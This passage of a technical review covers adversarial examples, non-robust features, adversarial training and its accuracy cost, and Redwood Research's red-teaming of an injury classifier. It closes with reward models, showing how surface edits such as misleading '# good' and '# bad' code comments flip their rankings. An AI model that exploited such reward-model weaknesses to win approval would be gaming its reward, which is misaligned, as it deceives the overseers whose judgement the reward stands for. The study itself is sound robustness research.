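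The table gives some of the results. Here ε is the ℓ2 limit used to train the network that supplied the rebuilt images, and ImageNet-9 is a smaller-format version of restricted ImageNet.

| Data set and new labels | Guessing | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt images, ε = 1/4 | Rebuilt images, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 10% | 46.8% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deterministic | 10% | 21.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
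| ImageNet-9, random | 11.1% | 49.2% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, deterministic | 11.1% | 38.3% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

The deterministic results are more informative, because leaked robust cues could only have lowered them. They are just a few points above chance on CIFAR-10 but about twice chance on ImageNet-9. The researchers treat them as a lower limit on what type B features contribute.

Another possible explanation is that some fragile patterns survived the rebuilding, which Crawford and colleagues' work on the robust data set also leaves open. The networks could then have used those patterns whether or not they were parts of recognisable things. The experiment also does not identify any particular fragment. The nose and the whiskers are illustrations, and the paper does not rule out that networks learn type C features as well.

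If one recognisable thing has many predictive fragments, separately trained networks may learn different ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a network trained to resist very small attacks (ε = 1/16). The networks thus seem to share more of their slightly robust features than of their most fragile ones. Consistent with this, attacks computed on a slightly robust network fooled other networks more often than attacks computed on an ordinary one. The difference was largest for targeted attacks, which mostly failed to transfer from an ordinary network.

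People may also be able to perceive some of what networks respond to. Buckner cites one experiment in which altered pictures misled people who had only a short time to look. In another, people guessed which labels a machine would give to adversarial images and did much better than chance for most kinds of image. But the second experiment used pictures that look like nonsense, not photographs with faint changes, so it provides little evidence about the fragile features in an ordinary photograph.

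### Usefulness under other training objectives

A network trained on labels will use anything that goes with them, including a meaningless mark that someone has planted in the training pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, therefore argued that predicting labels for such a network is too weak a test. They expected a truly useful feature to help under other training objectives too, and compared four:

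- **Supervised learning**, the usual method, trains a network to predict labels.
- **Contrastive learning** trains it to give similar internal values to two altered versions of the same picture and different values to different pictures.
- **Masked image modelling** hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- **Diffusion** adds noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

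The last three need no labels. Li and colleagues used supervised networks to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. They trained a network on each version with each objective, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal values, using the labels of that version. Finally, they measured accuracy on the ordinary test images and calculated

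relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the version / accuracy after training on the original images

A set of features counts as useful across objectives only if it does well under all four, so its overall score is the lowest of the four. On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust features scored 0.880 under supervised learning and 0.861 under diffusion, while non-robust ones scored 0.645 and 0.141.

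They also took non-robust features from networks trained without labels. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of new networks trained on these features. Guessing gives 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

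Each set of features worked best under the objective that had produced it, although the masked-image features were almost as useful for contrastive learning. Attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between objectives, even when the architecture was the same. In one test, an attack on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. But a simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal values away from their original ones, reduced it to 33.2%, so some of the gap comes from the details of the contrastive attack. Li and colleagues accept that the separation between objectives is not absolute.

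They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to an objective and not real features. This limits the 2019 claim without refuting it, because the 2019 definition of a useful feature does not require that a network trained without labels would discover it. The experiment's design also makes low scores likely. In the non-robust version of the dataset, a picture labelled "dog" may visibly show a ship. A network trained without labels is likely to represent the ship and not the faint dog pattern, which leaves the linear classifier little information for predicting the label. A low score may therefore mean only that training with that objective does not pick up the pattern.

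Some of the low scores are still well above chance. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.433 under contrastive learning. If accuracy on the original images was about 78.5%, as in the attack test, the non-robust features classified roughly 34% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The results of Li and colleagues indicate that the training objective helps determine which fragile features a network learns. This is a better argument against a stronger reading of the original paper, that any capable learner would find the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues' description of fragility as a misalignment between people's idea of robustness and the "inherent geometry of the data" could suggest that reading.

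In tests by Li and colleagues, the robust data set also gave only limited protection. They built one version from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and tested new networks with AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255. The supervised network had a robust accuracy of 3.5%, and the lowest figure for the four objectives was 0.2%. With a version built from a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, supervised learning gave 18.9% at a limit of 0.5, close to the 21.9% in the original paper. Routine training choices also mattered. In a comparison on the same kind of data, randomly flipping, cropping and recolouring the training images raised robust accuracy from 8.2% to 20.8%. Li and colleagues infer that the data cannot be the only source of fragility, which agrees with the evidence for adversarial bugs.

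### Medical images and damaged pictures

Even with the usual objective, fragile features may stop predicting when the pictures themselves change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tested this by repeating the relabelling experiment on five small collections of medical images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The experiment used random target classes and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255.

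The scores here are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class so that common classes do not dominate. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine classes, a network trained this way scored 59.24% on ordinary test images, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it scored 81.62%. Because the labels were random, leaked robust cues may explain part of these scores.

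The researchers then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both on clean images and on images damaged by noise, blur, contrast changes, file compression and other corruptions.

| Data set and training | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
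| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training, which discourages fragile features, lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five collections, but on most of them it raised accuracy on damaged images by 8 to 33 points. In most cases, the networks trained only on fragile features did barely better than guessing on damaged images. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the network trained on fragile features still did well on damaged images and adversarial training brought no advantage.

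These results suggest that many of the patterns an attacker can reverse are also vulnerable to damage that wasn't designed to fool the network. They don't prove that the fragile features caused the whole difference, because adversarial training changes other things about a network. The researchers also didn't train any network on damaged images, which might have narrowed the gap. All the damage was artificial, and they recommend further tests on images from other sources.

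Adversarial training made networks worse on foggy pictures. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the effect of adversarial training depends on the type of damage. An adversarially trained network relies less on fine detail, which noise, blur and compression mostly disturb, and more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. Resistance to small attacks is therefore not a general measure of how far a network's features can be trusted on new data.

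### Ordinary photographs that fragile cues may spoil

A feature that predicts the label on average, but not perfectly, must point to the wrong label in some pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that fragile features mislead networks in this way on unaltered photographs. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and called an image "jammed" if the ordinary network misclassified it and the adversarially trained one did not.

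One comparison used two ResNet-50 networks, one of which was trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 1. In this comparison, 2,140 images (4.28%) were jammed, and only the ordinary network classified another 5,002 (10.00%) correctly. Zhang and colleagues call those 5,002 images spurious because they attribute the ordinary network's success on them to fragile shortcuts. Both networks were right on 66.14% of the images, and both were wrong on 19.57%. Across the six pairs of networks in their main comparison, 4.3% to 5.0% of the images were jammed.

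To test whether fine detail was responsible, they removed some of it with a low-pass filter. A moderate filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed images from zero to 31.8% and lowered its accuracy on the images both networks had got right from 100% to 85.1%. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy on the spurious images from 100% to 23.7%.

Next, they tried to move the misleading detail to other pictures by combining the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the new picture the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. When they split a jammed image and reassembled it from its own frequencies, the network made the same mistake in 99.9% of cases, so the processing did not cause the low rate. They conclude that the fine detail misleads the network only in combination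 with the layout of the picture it came from, and they call this dependence spectral-spatial locking.

Small shifts also changed which images were jammed. After Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges and resized the pictures, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images were no longer jammed, but 873 others became jammed. Different architectures mostly had different jammed images. The overlap, measured as the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either, was usually below 0.15. The researchers infer that small changes move the failures to other images instead of removing them.

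But we can't tell why two networks disagree from the disagreement alone. Any two imperfect classifiers will disagree on some inputs, and each will be right on some of them. This happens even in the two-coordinate example, which has no fine detail or spatial layout. The ordinary classifier is wrong and the best robust one is right on about 0.5% of unattacked inputs, because x₂ sometimes has the wrong sign by chance. The reverse happens on about 10%. Showing that jamming is special would require comparing the 4 to 5% with the disagreement between two ordinary networks trained from different random starts, and Zhang and colleagues do not report this control.

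The filtering test has a related weakness. The ordinary network's accuracy on jammed images is zero by definition, so no change to the images can lower it. For the other two groups, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. The results therefore move in opposite directions partly because of how the images were chosen. The 31.8% recovery shows that many of the errors depend on fine detail, but many may be borderline cases that various small changes would correct. The turnover after a 2% crop fits this explanation, as does the ordinary ResNet-50's average confidence of only about 52% on jammed images.

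The grafting result also has more than one possible explanation. Both networks had recognised the pictures that received the foreign detail, so the pictures' broad shapes may have given strong evidence for the right label. The foreign detail could have carried a misleading signal too weak to overcome this evidence. Locking remains possible, but the experiment does not establish it as the cause of jammed images in general.

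### Artefacts or real regularities

It is partly a philosophical question whether the fragile patterns that predict labels are real properties of the objects. Buckner relates it to a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet only "green" seems a sensible basis for predicting the colour of later emeralds. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people find some properties natural because evolution made them sensitive to properties that helped their ancestors. As Buckner points out, this does not rule out good predictions from properties people find unnatural. A neural network might use some that people cannot see.

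Buckner objects to the assumption that every pattern must be either signal or noise. The relabelling experiments suggest that fragile features are not just noise, but they could still be artefacts, which the method of observation helps to create. For example, a lens flare in a photograph gives reliable information about where the light source is, but the bright disc it shows is not in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight gave him a visual disturbance associated with migraine. It happened nowhere else during his stay, so it perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

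The opposite mistake is to dismiss a pattern because people cannot see it. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. These contrasts can matter when the birds choose a mate. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends partly on one's purpose. For example, a film director may want lens flares in a scene.

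He proposes three ways to investigate. One is to classify the fragile features and trace each type to its cause. He starts with Goh's two constructions and suggests that the sums of weak patterns might be worth keeping, but not the contaminated features. Tracing causes has worked before. Image-generating networks used to produce faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers could reduce or remove once they had traced them to a particular processing step.

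Another approach is triangulation, in which researchers apply very different methods to the same data and trust a pattern more if several of them find it. The evidence from triangulation on fragile features is mixed. Networks with different architectures learn many of the same features, which is evidence that the features aren't artefacts of one design. Li and colleagues found much less agreement between networks trained with different objectives, which suggests that the features depend partly on how a network is trained. But triangulation requires knowing which differences between methods matter, as Buckner acknowledges. If networks trained with a particular objective don't learn faint patterns, we can't use them to judge whether those patterns are real.

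Buckner's last proposal is to find the source of a pattern by intervening. Treating the migraine would remove the disturbance without changing the forest, which shows that the disturbance is not a property of the forest. With photographs, one could vary the object and the camera separately. A fragile pattern that comes from a dog's coat should persist when the same dog is photographed with a different camera, and one that comes from the camera should persist when the dog is out of the picture. Buckner warns that requiring a successful intervention in every case may be too strict, because some sciences rely on patterns that hold across many situations but that nobody can manipulate.

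## Training classifiers not to use non-robust features

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fragile patterns, even if the developer hasn't identified them. Throughout training, the developer alters images to fool the network and trains it to label the altered images correctly. Patterns that an attacker can reverse then predict the label poorly, so the network learns to rely on them less.

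### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write the task as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the adversarial loss introduced earlier. The inner problem is to find the attack, and the outer problem is to choose the weights θ. With the settings Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images, including perhaps a photograph of a dog, and give each one a small random change within the limit of 8/255.
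2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of untargeted PGD, moving each pixel value by 2/255 per step.
3. Keep the label "dog" and compute the loss on the attacked image.
4. Hold the images fixed and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the attacked images, take the next batch and attack the updated network.

The attack has to start afresh each time because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Step 4 treats the attacked images as constants, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and step 2 finds the worst change. With neural networks and PGD, both conditions hold only approximately.

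The method takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, reduced the total compute by 8 to 25%, with comparable or better robustness, by training the network in the ordinary way first and attacking it only later. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unmodified images, because the boundary it has to learn is more complicated.

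### Why fragile features lose their weight

A linear classifier shows how the attack changes what the network learns. Take the simple loss from the earlier discussion of ordinary training, −y · (w · x), and let the attacker move every input value by up to ε. The worst change pushes each value against the label, so a value xᵢ with a positive weight wᵢ contributes on average

− wᵢ · ( E[ y · xᵢ ] − ε )

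Using a value lowers the loss only if its average signal is larger than ε. Without an attacker, ε is zero, so using any value that is positively correlated with the label lowers the loss. The cut-off is less abrupt for realistic losses, which is why the best robust classifier in the two-coordinate example kept a modest weight on x₂.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, observed a similar cut-off in linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. They also got a robust classifier from ordinary training by using only the well-correlated pixels. As they added more pixels, its standard accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

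The same change makes gradients easier for people to read. The gradient of a linear classifier's score with respect to the pixels is its list of weights. A picture of those weights looks like noise when they are spread over hundreds of weakly predictive pixels, but starts to resemble the strokes of a digit when they are concentrated on the strongly predictive ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary deep networks also looked noisy, while those of adversarially trained ones followed edges and other visible features of the object.

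Their explanation is that people don't notice the changes in the perturbation set, so a network that has learned to ignore those changes has become a little more like human vision. They also attacked both kinds of network, allowing far larger perturbations than any used in training. The pictures that fooled the ordinary network still looked like the original with noise added, while those that fooled the robust network often looked like members of another class.

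However, readable gradients do not guarantee human categories. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks to synthesise images, evaluated 17 other robust classifiers, and concluded that adversarially robust classifiers do not necessarily categorise images as humans do.

### An example with 900 weak features

Discarding fragile features lowers accuracy if they carry information that the other features don't. Tsipras and colleagues show this with an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features. Suppose there are 900, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 · y and variance 1.

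A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1 · y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.2 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 · y to −0.1 · y, which makes their average wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift only moves x₁ from 1 to 0.8. Its sign stays the same, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

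No cleverer combination escapes this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if x₁ is right with probability p, and the attacker can shift each feature by at least twice the weak features' mean, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − standard accuracy)

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% standard accuracy can have at most 1.9%.

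The factor arises because the attack makes common inputs look like rare ones. For 95% of positive inputs, x₁ = +1. The attack gives the weak features of these inputs the same distribution as in the negative class, so they look just like the 5% of unattacked negative inputs for which x₁ is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so classifying more of one group correctly means misclassifying more of the other. Each point of standard accuracy it loses on the rare inputs gains it 0.95/0.05 = 19 points of accuracy under attack on the common ones, so losing all five points gains 95.

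More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. The conflict does depend on p being less than 1. If x₁ always matched the label, a classifier that used only x₁ would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Tsipras and colleagues allow that such a classifier may exist for a real benchmark, and note that researchers commonly assume one does, citing humans as an example. But they add that robust training could still reduce accuracy there if current networks get part of their performance from fragile features.

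In their experiments on real images, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, because ignoring small changes kept the network from fitting chance patterns in the sample. With the full data sets, it lowered standard accuracy.

### The cost in practice

Bunzel measured this loss of standard accuracy for 186 robust models in four categories of the RobustBench leaderboard. Most robustness papers report how well a model does with and without an attack, but not how well an ordinary model would have done. Bunzel compared each robust model's standard accuracy with that of the best ordinary model for the data set and that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but 100 categories. The accuracies in the table are averages over the robust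 models, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Data set and limit | Models | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Behind best ordinary model | Behind matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

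The last column gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness itself, since robust models often use weaker architectures than the best ordinary ones. About half of these matches are only approximate, but the average loss is still between 4 and 14 points when only exact matches are counted. The largest advantage of any robust model over its match was 0.4 points.

The loss of accuracy is consistent, but these figures can't show how much of it is unavoidable. A network may lose accuracy because the fragile features carried information that no robust feature supplies, as in the 900-feature example, or because current training methods fail to find robust features that could replace them. MixedNUTS, a hybrid of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model in the first row, 4.3 points, which hints that some of the loss is avoidable.

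### Records and the effect of scale

In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks at a limit of 8/255. By 2023, the record on RobustBench was about 71%. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a test that includes attacks with and without access to the network's internals. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 74% in 2024. MeanSparse, with the 75.28% mentioned earlier, leads its category in Bunzel's survey of July 2026, and no entry in that category is more recent than 2024.

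On ImageNet the usual limit is half as large, 4/255, and the 30 robust models average 46.7%. The ten most robust average 77.9% standard accuracy, about 13 points below the best ordinary model.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million artificial images from generative models. (The real training set has only 50,000.) They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

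loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is what remains however large they get. Both B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. With realistic images, the best use of extra computing power was to enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion from one family of networks and one training recipe, so the exact number is unreliable. But scaling this recipe would be impractical even if the true number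 were much smaller, so they call for better algorithms and architectures.

The predicted ceiling of 90% matches their estimate for people, who reject the original label of about a tenth of the attacked images. They attacked a robust network, and earlier work they cite found that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. This fits what Tsipras and colleagues observed, that attacks on robust networks produce recognisable features of other classes. If the estimate for people is right, the best network scores about 15 points below them. To score much above 90%, a network would have to keep original labels that people reject.

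### Protection against the changes used in training

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the set of perturbations its developer chose, and often little beyond it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of digit classifiers trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which have very little robustness at 0.4. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues tested likewise lost most of its robustness at twice its training limit.

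Changing the measure of distance has a similar effect. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten models when the test takes the worst result over several distance measures. Networks also face changes that no distance measure describes well, including rotations and fog. Adversarial training can help with some of these and hurt with others, as the results for damaged medical images and foggy photographs show.

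Training against a larger set of changes works only as long as none of them alters what the picture shows.

### Ignoring changes that alter the true class

Networks can also have the reverse of ordinary fragility, which Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance. An overly invariant network keeps its answer when a change alters what the picture shows. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the network still labels it "3". Such a picture is called an invariance adversarial example.

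The problem arises because the distance between two images, measured by their pixel values, does not follow human judgement of how different they are. Researchers replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same ℓ2 length to the original. People can see the pineapple but not the noise. A network that withstands every change of that length will give both altered images the same label as the original, and a network that labels the pineapple correctly must be vulnerable to some other changes of that length.

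A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original task. If some measure always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every picture correctly, by giving it the class of the nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues produced invariance examples automatically by finding the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changing the original to look more like it, within a limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

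These examples undermine even a mathematical guarantee. Another group had proved that its digit classifier would still label at least 87% of test images correctly after any change of up to 0.4. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the automatic examples, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it relies on a definition in which the original label is correct for every picture within the limit.

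A limit smaller than 0.4 would avoid the worst cases, but it would not remove the effect. At 0.4, an attacker can darken white pixels to 0.6 and brighten black ones to 0.4, which leaves little contrast. But even networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against changes smaller than 0.1 did worse on the invariance examples than an undefended network. On the automatically generated examples at 0.3 that had changed people's answers, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never gave it.

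Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test images because the data contain overly robust features, which predict the label and resist large changes but don't define the digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, where all the digits are centred and cleaned up, and it withstands changes of 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 that way. Robustness to small changes therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the features people use.

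Randomly rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse on the invariance examples than an undefended network.

### A clear category in text

For text, a limit on the size of the change is even less useful. A writer can reword a whole passage without affecting what happens in it, or reverse its meaning with one word. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) therefore let their attackers write anything, as long as people agreed on the correct label.

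The researchers worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted a language model to continue stories without injuring any character. They chose injury because people without special training can usually recognise it. The model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction, and a classifier with 304 million weights rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury. The researchers wanted to prevent the classifier from accepting a passage that contained an injury.

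They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of which contained an injury. They then added adversarial examples in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 passages, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, the language model GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 more passages using a tool that showed which words influenced the classifier and suggested alternatives. People labelled every passage, including the unsuccessful attempts. To make the comparison fair, they trained each new classifier on the same total number of passages as the first.

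Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures were also less blatant on average. In samples of ten failures, the worst for the first classifier had a character lose a hand, while the worst for the final classifier was a passage set in the afterlife that only implied a character's father had died.

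But an attacker with half an hour could still succeed, and members of the research team found more obvious failures than the contractors did. Most of the new failures also occurred with the earlier classifiers, so the three rounds had missed these weaknesses.

Performance on ordinary stories did not measurably improve. In a test set of 100,033 passages, the first and last classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, using a threshold so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. With so few misses, even a test this large could hardly have detected an improvement. The results do show that a classifier can catch almost every injury in ordinary stories and still fail within minutes when someone searches for its mistakes.

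The failures may not be due to non-robust features in the sense used for images. An attacker could change the story as much as necessary, and a small model may miss an implied injury because it does not understand the passage. Ziegler and colleagues thought that poor understanding caused many of the failures and that larger models would fail this way far less often. They still expected the basic situation to remain the same, because the most advanced models of 2022 also failed to understand many things that people understand.

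In later work, adversarial training also helped larger models that take both pictures and text, at least against attacks on the pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares three versions of LLaVA, a language model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the version without adversarial training scored an average of only 1.0 on four benchmarks. Versions with more adversarial training were much more robust, and the most robust one received it both while its image component learned from web-scale data and while the whole model learned to follow instructions.

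These models can be trained with automatic attacks because a small change to a picture rarely alters the right answer. With unrestricted text, someone has to judge whether each new passage still describes an injury. Ziegler and colleagues had no automatic way to do that, so they relied on the judgement of paid labellers at every stage of the classifier's training.

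## What learned models of human approval rely on

The injury classifier learned one fairly clear category, and people labelled every passage. Chatbot developers usually need to model a broader category, the answers people approve of. They train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the answer. They then use that number to train or steer the policy, the model that writes the answers. Reward models are the closest existing thing to a classifier of overseers' approval.

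### Learning a score from choices

Developers mostly collect choices between two answers, not marks for single ones. A training example consists of a prompt x, the answer y_w that a person chose and the answer y_l that they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

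Training adjusts the weights of the reward model r to minimise the average of

− log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so it predicts a 69% probability that a person will choose A. If the person does choose A, the loss is 0.37, and if they choose B, it is 1.17. Training then adjusts the two scores to make the person's choice more probable, and the adjustment is more than twice as strong if they chose B. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

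A reward model is trained on which answer a person chose, not on why they chose it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a data set used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A model whose only input was whether each answer used a list would minimise its loss by giving lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. It would learn the same bonus whether lists made the answers clearer or annotators just liked how lists looked.

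### Errors of prediction and errors of judgement

Suppose a user writes that the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1918 and asks for a short account of it. One answer accepts the date, and another corrects it to 1919. An overseer who doesn't check the date chooses the first answer because it reads more pleasantly. If a reward model also scores that answer higher, it has predicted the overseer's choice correctly. The overseer has made an error of judgement, because they would have chosen the correction if they had known the date. If the overseer does check and chooses the correction, but the reward model still scores the first answer higher, the model has made an error of prediction.

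The two errors add up. If r is the model's score, v is the overseer's verdict on the same scale, and v* is the verdict the overseer would give if fully informed, then

r − v* = (r − v) + (v − v*)

More comparisons, a larger model or a better training method can reduce r − v but not v − v*, because every training label comes from v. In the example, a better reward model would only learn more reliably that this overseer lets wrong dates pass. Correcting that requires different labels, for instance from overseers with the time and tools to check.

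### Rewriting answers while keeping their meaning

If someone rewords two answers without changing their meaning, an overseer should normally still prefer the same one. A reward model whose ranking changes has therefore mispredicted the overseer's preference on at least one version. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *reWordBench* to ten reward models that were near the top of a standard benchmark, RewardBench, in December 2024. Each benchmark item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a model gets the item right if it ranks the better answer higher. The researchers made 28 kinds of edit that should not change which answer is better. The table gives accuracy before and after some of these edits for three of the models, where guessing would give 50%.

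| Edit | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Exchanged answer formats in maths | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" on the better program, "# good" on the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
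| "# bad" on both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |

The format row shows the effect of a shortcut in RewardBench's maths items, where the correct solution always put its final answer in a box and the wrong one always put it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the smallest of the three models lost more than 20 points, while InternLM2 lost nothing. The code comments had the largest effect, although they don't change what a program does. Two of the three models fell below chance, so the comments affected their scores more than the code did.

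These figures probably understate how often rankings change, because items that go from wrong to right cancel out items that go from right to wrong. For one reward model, typing errors raised accuracy from 75% to 81%. Wu and colleagues designed the edits by hand without tuning them to any model, so a deliberate attacker should be able to lower accuracy further. Among the seven models that score answers one at a time, the one with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

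Some of the lost accuracy might come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since a language model wrote them. This risk seems small. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used a different language model to reword answers and reports that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept their meaning in a manual check. The results for look-alike characters are harder to interpret. This edit replaces Latin letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same on screen, so it is the closest of the edits to an invisible change to a photograph. But a language model receives these characters as rare, unfamiliar symbols, so accuracy near 50% may mean that the model could no longer read the text, not that the edit reversed a pattern it relied on.

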